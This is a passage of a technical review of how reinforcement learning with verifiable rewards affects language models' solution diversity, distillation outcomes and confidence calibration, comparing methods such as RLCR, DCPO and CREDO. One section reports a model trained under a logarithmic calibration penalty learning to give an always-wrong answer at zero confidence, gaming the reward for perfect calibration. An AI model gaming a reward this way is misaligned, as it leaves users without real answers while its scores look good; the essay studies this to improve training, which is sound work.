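The average reward is 0.31, and the advantage is the reward minus this average. The product of probability and advantage is 0.146 for the decent opening and 0.006 for the excellent one, so training raises the decent opening's score about 25 times as fast. Once the model chooses the decent opening 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the average reward is 0.60 and both products are about 0.003. After that, the excellent opening can gain on the decent one, but only if the model still samples it, and early training may already have made it too rare.

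Training for longer is not always enough to reach the second stage. Pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a decline when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

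They blame training on questions that the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of 12.5%, at which pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on a few solutions. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. (Their reward gave −1 to every wrong answer without comparing it with the rest of the group, so a group of failures still lowered the probability of those answers.)

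The method they built on this idea, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no successes. On the 2025 AIME, it reached a pass@256 of 63.3% (19 of 30 questions), compared with 53.3% (16) for the base model and 46.7% (14) for GRPO. On the other two hard benchmarks, its pass@256 only matched the base model's. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was also lower than GRPO's (37.1% against 39.6%), although both beat the base model's 28.5%.

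Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that, even with ordinary RLVR, a trained model solved some problems at least once in 256 attempts that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. A larger number of problems went from at least one success to none. A drop in pass@256 therefore doesn't rule out that a model has learned to solve some new problems.

### What a teacher can add

Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model at both small and large k, so the curves didn't cross as they did after reinforcement learning. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

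To find out what the teacher had contributed, Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained the first on about 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues trained the second on correct answers from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, but only to questions that the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. They intended the second to learn the teacher's way of reasoning but no new mathematics.

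The DeepSeek version reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on the 2025 AIME. The base model reached 56.7% and didn't improve with another 256 attempts. The reasoning-only version raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, much as the RLVR model's had. The base model had rarely solved 18 of the test questions. The success rate fell to zero on seven of these in the reasoning-only version and on two in the DeepSeek version. Chance doesn't readily explain a loss of seven, so the evidence that training sacrificed hard questions is stronger for the reasoning-only version than for RLVR.

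From this, Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises pass@k only when the teacher provides new knowledge. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge, because the DeepSeek version learned from a different teacher and from at least 25 times as many answers. The other version had at most four answers for each of 7,500 questions. The conference version of the paper, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, calls the knowledge explanation a conjecture.

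Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning does more than make a model repeat its existing successes. SFT on the 1.5B model's own correct answers raised its test accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 63.4%. SFT on correct answers from its RLVR-trained version raised it to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. They infer that RLVR produced better answers than any in the original model's distribution. But the original model may have been able to produce such answers too, with few of them appearing in a random sample of its correct ones.

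A small amount of training on a teacher's solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, may widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with 7B to 8B parameters, some of them already post-trained. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. Averaged over the models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points from the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

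Sixty worked solutions can't contain much mathematical knowledge, and the researchers had asked the teacher to show habits such as checking its work and trying several approaches. Their result is therefore in tension with Kim and colleagues' view that reasoning patterns alone don't expand the range of problems a model can solve.

### Elicitation and creation

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish elicitation, which makes behaviour a model could already produce more likely, from creation, which extends what the model can reach. Because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, they define reach as what a model can produce within a practical budget of samples, search and training. For example, a question that a model answers correctly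 in 0.1% of attempts is out of reach with eight attempts, which give a 0.8% chance of at least one success, but within reach with 1,000, which give a 63% chance.

Elicitation can still produce a large gain. Suppose a model gives a correct solution with probability 0.1% and a common mistake with probability 90%, and the rewards are 1 and 0. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the solution's probability to the mistake's by e^(1/β). At β = 0.2, the mistake is still about six times as likely as the solution. At β = 0.1, the solution is about 24 times as likely as the mistake. On a test with one attempt per question, the model would seem to gain a new skill suddenly, although it could already have found the solution with enough attempts.

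Li and Liu use "creation" only for cases where ordinary sampling almost never succeeds, such as a solution that requires several unlikely steps in a row. Search, tools or new information can help in these cases, and Clay and colleagues found that partial credit can too. SFT and reinforcement learning can each fall on either side of the distinction. Because the distinction depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, a claim that RLVR created an ability, or failed to, means little without that number.

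Evidence from inside models is more limited. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of RLVR and trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from its internal activations. The classifiers performed about equally well throughout, and the researchers take this as a sign that RLVR brings out the model's best reasoning without changing it. But recognising a planted mistake is a different ability from solving a new problem, and OLMo-2-1B is a very small model.

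RLVR's effect on the range of problems a model can solve may depend on the model's size. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with SFT at 7B and 32B and reports a much smaller advantage for RLVR at 32B. The paper interprets this as evidence that RLVR improves reasoning in small models but makes sampling more efficient in large ones. The gap could also have narrowed because SFT works better at 32B, and comparing the two methods doesn't show what the base model would have solved with more attempts.

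Results on models of 1B to 32B parameters, mostly in mathematics, don't establish a limit for today's frontier models, which have proved open mathematical conjectures. Those proofs don't settle the debate in favour of reinforcement learning either, because pretraining, tools and extensive search may all have contributed. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing each model with its own base model, giving both the same tools and the same large number of attempts.

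## What does reinforcement learning do to a model's confidence?

Training that concentrates probability on fewer solutions can also make a model more certain of its answers, including wrong ones. Researchers have reported this overconfidence after both RLHF and RLVR. How severe it appears depends on how they measure confidence and whether accuracy also rose.

### Two ways to measure confidence

A model's token-probability confidence can differ from its stated confidence. A model that gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.8 has a token-probability confidence of 80%. If it is prompted to state its confidence as a number, it generates that number like any other text, so the number may not be 80%.

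After RLHF, a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence often disagree. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence with a simple numerical correction was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with less than half the expected calibration error.

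Written reasoning makes token probabilities harder to interpret. A model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so when it writes that answer, the tokens have a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a 7B model after RLVR. The probabilities of its answer tokens were much too high, although they still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did.

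Most users see neither number and have to judge from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 64% for hedged ones, so a missing hedge was weak evidence that an answer was right. The study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of this the training caused.

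### Calibration before and after human feedback

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, because its loss penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on a set of two-option questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.98. If the model gave the answer a probability of 0.6, the loss would be 0.67, so further training pushes the probability down. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training has not reached a minimum if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. They note that this rules out only one kind of miscalibration and doesn't guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE).

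Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards they matched it much less closely. The best-known evidence of this effect is a pair of plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which Kalai and colleagues reprint.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO. It measures confidence from the spread of a model's possible answers, treating different wordings of the same answer as one. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the explanation, since SFT keeps the pretraining loss and DPO doesn't. However, SFT can also lead to overconfidence when a student model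 copies a teacher's answers. The comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, not from text the model has just written.

Some of this damage is easy to repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers tested a model trained with Bai and colleagues' RLHF method and found that it looked very miscalibrated. They then adjusted its temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even:

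new probability = (old probability)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all options)

A temperature of 2.5, the value the researchers used, lowers 98% confidence on a two-option question to 83%. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on several unrelated tests. Because the adjustment never changes which option is most likely, the model must have kept much of its information about which questions were hard. RLHF had mainly exaggerated the differences between its probabilities. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

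Later work found that one temperature isn't always enough. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF distorts calibration by varying amounts. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to correct that of post-trained models. This cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, and cut ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT and DPO.

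A full post-training recipe can improve a model's calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions and reports lower ECE after post-training at every size. AUROC also rose. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. Qwen3 went through several kinds of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

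### Rising confidence under RLVR

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. Over about 120 steps, the model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer.

The paper also reports a measure of overconfident error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The text attributes these figures to the 2024 AIME competition, but the table shows that they are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives these averages for both kinds of confidence.

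| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfident error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

After reinforcement learning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both token probabilities and the model's stated confidence, while overconfident error rose only for token probabilities. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell for both, and stated confidence became almost useless for spotting mistakes. AUROC did rise on all three code benchmarks that Ma and colleagues tested.

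The table reports an overconfident error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248, but by the paper's definition overconfident error is a part of ECE and can't be larger than it. Ma and colleagues probably averaged over only the answers in overconfident groups, in which case the gap between confidence and accuracy grew within those groups, but the groups may have contained fewer answers. The confidence of 0.98 must also come from different answers or a different calculation than the table. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.604 would give an ECE of at least 0.38, not 0.248. The rise in confidence is therefore better established than its effect on calibration.

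### Why ECE can fall as certainty rises

Damani and colleagues' results show how a model's stated confidence can rise while its ECE improves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from many of these questions. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

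| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, before RLVR | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests, after RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

After training, the model's stated confidence was nearly 100% on almost every answer, so its expected calibration error (ECE) roughly equaled its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests. If the model was overconfident throughout before training, its average confidence was then about 93%, which means confidence rose by about 7 points on both sets of tests. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but grew on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed.

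The trained model's ECE also varied widely with the difficulty of the test. It was 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, and 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it was right 12% of the time. When asked in SimpleQA who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, the trained model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The base model had named a different wrong person with 95% confidence, so reinforcement learning worsened existing overconfidence on this question.

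ECE on the other tests hardly changed when Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had already been through post-training. It went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B. The rise for Qwen2.5 also depended on the prompt. The base model gave its confidence as part of its answer, whereas the researchers asked the trained model for a number afterwards. When they had the trained model analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tests was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The base model might have improved with that prompt too, but the result suggests that some of the measured damage came from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence.

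### Rewarding only correctness

A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to remain uncertain. Suppose answers A and B to a question are both right and C is wrong. The expected reward is

E[r] = P(A) × 1 + P(B) × 1 + P(C) × 0 = P(A) + P(B)

The expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always answers A. Ma and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is built into this kind of training. They state that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer, but their proof shows that any split between A and B earns the same reward, as long as the model never answers C. In practice, training may still favour one correct answer, because the one the model samples most often gains probability fastest.

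A model's certainty about right answers becomes overconfidence if it is equally certain of wrong answers to new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen because a small change to a question can change the right answer while barely altering the model's probabilities. The rise in confidence they measured is consistent with this, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. The argument also has little bearing on the confidence a model states. Damani and colleagues never asked for a confidence number during ordinary RLVR, so the reward couldn't have directly favoured high ones.

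Rewarding only correct answers also rewards guessing, which is why RLVR can make models less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. They apply this result mainly to the benchmarks developers compete on, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

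Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. Under their proposed grading, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (their paper misprints it as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

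This is a mathematical argument, but one of Damani and colleagues' experiments supports it. They trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told it always to answer and asked how confident it was. Compared with ordinary RLVR, its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.35 instead of 0.46 on the other tests, with almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA. Paying for guesses therefore explains some of the overconfidence, but most of it remained. (Both Damani's and Ma's teams also developed rewards for accurate confidence itself.)

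### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO can itself add overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model predicts the true probability, so it should produce calibrated predictions.

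Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model makes two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The prediction of 0.9 earns 0.25 more than the other if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so on average it earns about 0.15 less (0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25). But in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns every difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The prediction of 0.9 then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards the higher number, because the scaling has removed the information that confident mistakes are penalized more.

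Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a simple model that chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. With ordinary GRPO, it ended up predicting 1% or 99% for every category, and its ECE was 0.239. Without the division, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect the activity of certain other genes, using results from real experiments. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO, 0.036 without the division and 0.038 with PPO. Accuracy was 67 or 68% in all three cases.

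This is the most direct experimental evidence for any of the causes, because the researchers changed only one part of the algorithm. It is limited, though, because the experiments tested predictions of random events, not mathematics problems with fixed answers. The researchers also evaluated the GRPO model late in training, after its reward on validation questions had begun to fall, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably have seen less damage. The division can't explain Damani and colleagues' results, because they had switched it off.

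### Reward models that prefer confident wording

In RLHF, the reward itself may favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence on common-sense questions from 0 to 10. A Llama3-8B model trained with PPO gave mostly high ratings, while the SFT model it started from used more of the scale. A model trained with DPO showed the same change.

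The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, adding a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was poor. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared wordings instead of numbers. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatically confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9, so it penalised doubt heavily but didn't reward extra emphasis. Language models still preferred emphatic wording to hedges at the maximum temperature, so the remedy that worked on token probabilities doesn't work on wording.

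To test whether the bias causes overconfidence, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. PPO with the new reward model produced better-calibrated models. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama3-8B's ECE was 6.4 points lower than after standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Asking the model for its confidence during training but keeping the old reward model worked less well, which is good evidence that the reward model's preference affects calibration.

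The reward model's bias toward high confidence ratings doesn't fully explain the overconfidence after standard PPO. The training prompts didn't ask for ratings, so the responses would rarely have included any for the reward model to score. A general bias toward confident wording could have had the same effect indirectly, but Leng and colleagues didn't test that.

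## Can calibration be rewarded without losing accuracy?

To prevent overconfidence, several teams have added a reward for accurate confidence to RLVR. The model states its confidence as a number after each answer, and the training program compares that number with the outcome. One danger is that a model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it always gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence. A calibration term can also reduce accuracy less drastically. Zhang and colleagues reported a drop of 8.7 points on science questions. The baseline is plain RLVR, which rewards only correctness.

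### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

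If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows why the method should work. The squared term is zero only when the model reports the true probability, which leaves an average reward of p². This rises with p, so more accurate answers always get a higher average reward. If the model reports the true probability, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gets 0.64 on average, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, and one that is certain to be wrong gets 0.

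Whether calibration can be rewarded without losing accuracy depends on how large the correctness reward is relative to the calibration penalty. If the penalty were doubled, a model that honestly reported its probability p of being correct would earn 2p² − p on average. That is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so on hard questions the model would do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence, which earns zero.

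The logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probabilities, has this problem at any fixed weight. It changes the reward to 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest reporting is still the best policy for a given answer, and the expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31, which is worse than the zero a model gets for a surely wrong answer at zero confidence. An honest attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

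Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an answer of −1 with zero confidence, though −1 was never correct. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, so its accuracy fell to 0 while its ECE was a perfect 0.00. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

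The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty reached 59.5% accuracy. The researchers suspect that whether it happens depends on the data and the model's size. The prompt may also matter, since the one for HotpotQA didn't suggest a way to give up. Also on HotpotQA, a model that plain RLVR had brought to 63.0% accuracy fell to 0 when the researchers removed the correctness reward and trained it further on the calibration term alone.

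### Small losses on HotpotQA

RLCR itself cost almost nothing in these experiments. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA or on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
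| Mathematics, plain RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so the difference in accuracy is nine questions and could easily be chance. The model's stated confidence covered most of the range, so its low ECE didn't come from giving the same confidence every time. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than after plain RLVR (an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.50). On unfamiliar tests the model was still noticeably miscalibrated, although much less than before.

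OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B also lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA relative to plain RLVR. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.38. Qwen3-8B improved less, with an ECE of 0.23 instead of 0.36.

RLCR required more computing power because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a confidence score, which raised the average length of its answers on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE rose to 0.09.

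One variant seemed to lose much more accuracy. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training. After RLCR, this copy scored only 43.8% on the other tests. They found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were about mathematics. An added instruction not to do this raised the score to 49.8%, so most of the loss was a formatting problem.

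### Larger losses on competition mathematics

Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with a reward for correctness alone. RLCR lost almost no accuracy on the easier MATH500.

They tested the GRPO model in two ways. In one, it only had to answer. In the other, it also had to state its confidence, which it had never practised. The table gives accuracy in per cent. (The AMC is the easier contest from which students qualify for the AIME.)

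| Model and task | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | AMC 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer only | 90.4 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 76.1 | 63.9 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, answer and confidence | 88.0 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 57.4 |
| RLCR, answer and confidence | 90.2 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 75.0 | 60.5 | 56.5 |

RLCR's average tax relative to GRPO is 0.9 points when both models state their confidence, and all of it comes from the AIME. The tax is 3.9 points for someone who doesn't need a confidence number and so would ask GRPO only for the answer. The AIME results are noisy, since a difference of 7.2 points is about two of the 30 questions.

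The losses were more consistent in other models. On all five tests, Qwen3-14B scored 2.4 to 6.7 points lower with RLCR than with GRPO. GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 21.4% to 36.3%, while RLCR raised it only to 28.8%, about half of GRPO's gain.

An independent comparison found a smaller tax. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B three times each with RLCR and GRPO. On average, RLCR scored 2.4 points below GRPO across seven mathematics tests and 2.8 points below across four programming tests. In single runs on smaller models, RLCR scored above GRPO, by 3.4 points at 1.7B parameters and 0.3 points at 4B.

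### The optimum and the path towards it

Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a conflict between two directions of training. Their proof considers one question at a time and makes two main assumptions. The model is overconfident on the question, and its right answers carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right answers more likely then also raises the model's average confidence, while the calibration term pushes average confidence down. They measure how far the two directions agree as

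−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(c, q)

where C is the average confidence and ℓ is the calibration loss. The covariance is positive by assumption, and so is the derivative when the model is overconfident. The whole expression is therefore negative, which means that the two directions conflict.

This proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss, but accuracy also changes during training, and higher accuracy can improve calibration. Suppose a model is right on 30% of its attempts, with 90% confidence when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 76%, which is 46 points too high. If it becomes right on 40% of its attempts, with the same confidence in each case, its average confidence rises to 78%, but the excess falls to 38 points.

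RLCR's formula implies a different conflict when confidence is low, though this is an inference that neither team reports testing. If the stated confidence stays at q, the expected reward 2pq − q² rises with p, the probability of a right answer, at a rate of 2q, compared with a constant 1 under plain RLVR. A right answer therefore earns 1.8 more than a wrong one at 90% confidence, but only 0.2 more at 10%. Once a model has learned to report low confidence on hard questions, the added reward for solving them is smaller, which would lower scores on the AIME but not on MATH500.

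Whether the weaker reward on hard questions affects training depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Damani and colleagues switched the division off, so the weaker reward applied in full. Their model still lost little accuracy, perhaps because few of their questions were as hard for it as the AIME. Ma and colleagues kept the division. If all the answers in a group state the same confidence, the division cancels the factor of 2q, and the advantages are the same as in plain GRPO.

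But the division doesn't remove the problem if the stated confidences differ. Suppose a group contains one right answer at 10% confidence, two wrong answers at 10% and one wrong answer at 70%. The rewards are 0.19, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.49.

| Answer | Advantage, plain GRPO | Advantage, RLCR with division |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 10% confidence | +1.73 | +1.08 |
| Wrong, 10% confidence | −0.58 | +0.28 |
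| Wrong, 10% confidence | −0.58 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, 70% confidence | −0.58 | −1.64 |

Under RLCR, training makes two of the wrong answers more likely, including all of their reasoning, because another wrong answer was more confident.

These results are consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which shows that the best possible policy for a question combines the most accurate answer with calibrated confidence. The theorem doesn't address how quickly training reaches that policy, and Ma and colleagues' runs lasted only about 120 steps. A run can have the same optimum as plain RLVR and still be less accurate when it stops.

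The theorem also considers each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a model could either be right half the time on each of two questions, or 90% of the time on one and 5% on the other. The first option is more accurate on average (50% against 47.5%), but the second earns a higher average reward under RLCR (0.41 against 0.25) because RLCR rewards p². If the shared weights force such a choice, even a fully trained model could be less accurate under RLCR.

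### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), keeps the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The confidence tokens get their own advantage, based on how close the number is to a target:

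target = 0.5 × (share of the group's answers that are right) + 0.5 × c

If two of eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. The group's share of right answers is steadier than a single outcome, and the second term teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the four-answer example above, DCPO would give the reasoning of every wrong answer the ordinary −0.58, regardless of the confidence that followed it.

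On the five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO without a confidence question and 4.3 points above RLCR. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. On three programming tests, its average accuracy was also about the same as GRPO's.

The most direct evidence about the cause of the tax comes from a run in which the researchers removed the separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.258, so the combined version was worse at both rather than trading one for the other. Another run gives reason for caution about differences of this size. Removing the group's share from the target should affect only the confidence tokens, yet accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Either training the confidence tokens alters the reasoning through shared weights, or results vary by a couple of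 points from run to run.

DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose a model is right on 30% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which ones. The targets are about 15% for wrong answers and 65% for right ones. The average absolute distance is smallest at the more common target, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting about 15%, half its true chance of being right. The average squared distance would be smallest at the average target across all attempts, which is 30%. The paper's proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a scoring rule without this flaw.

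### Confidence without a written number

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues argued that having models write their confidence as a number is part of the problem. Models tend to use only a few values, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence score. Because the number is randomly sampled as text, a training program can reward or penalise it but can't directly calculate how to correct it.

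Their method, CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analysed its uncertainty, the program reads the probabilities of these tokens:

confidence = P(high) ÷ [P(high) + P(low)]

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 75%. This value changes smoothly with the model's weights, so ordinary gradient training with a squared-error loss can move it towards a target like DCPO's. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer on correctness alone and rewards the written analysis separately.

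CREDO also uses the stated confidence to weight each answer. An answer gets more weight if the gap between its outcome and its stated confidence is larger than usual for its group. A right answer at 10% confidence therefore counts for more than usual, whereas under RLCR it gets very little reward.

The table gives Fan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Programming accuracy | Programming ECE |
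|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 60.0% | 0.064 |

DCPO again kept its accuracy, but in mathematics its ECE was no better than plain GRPO's. The evidence that separate rewards preserve accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that DCPO calibrates well.

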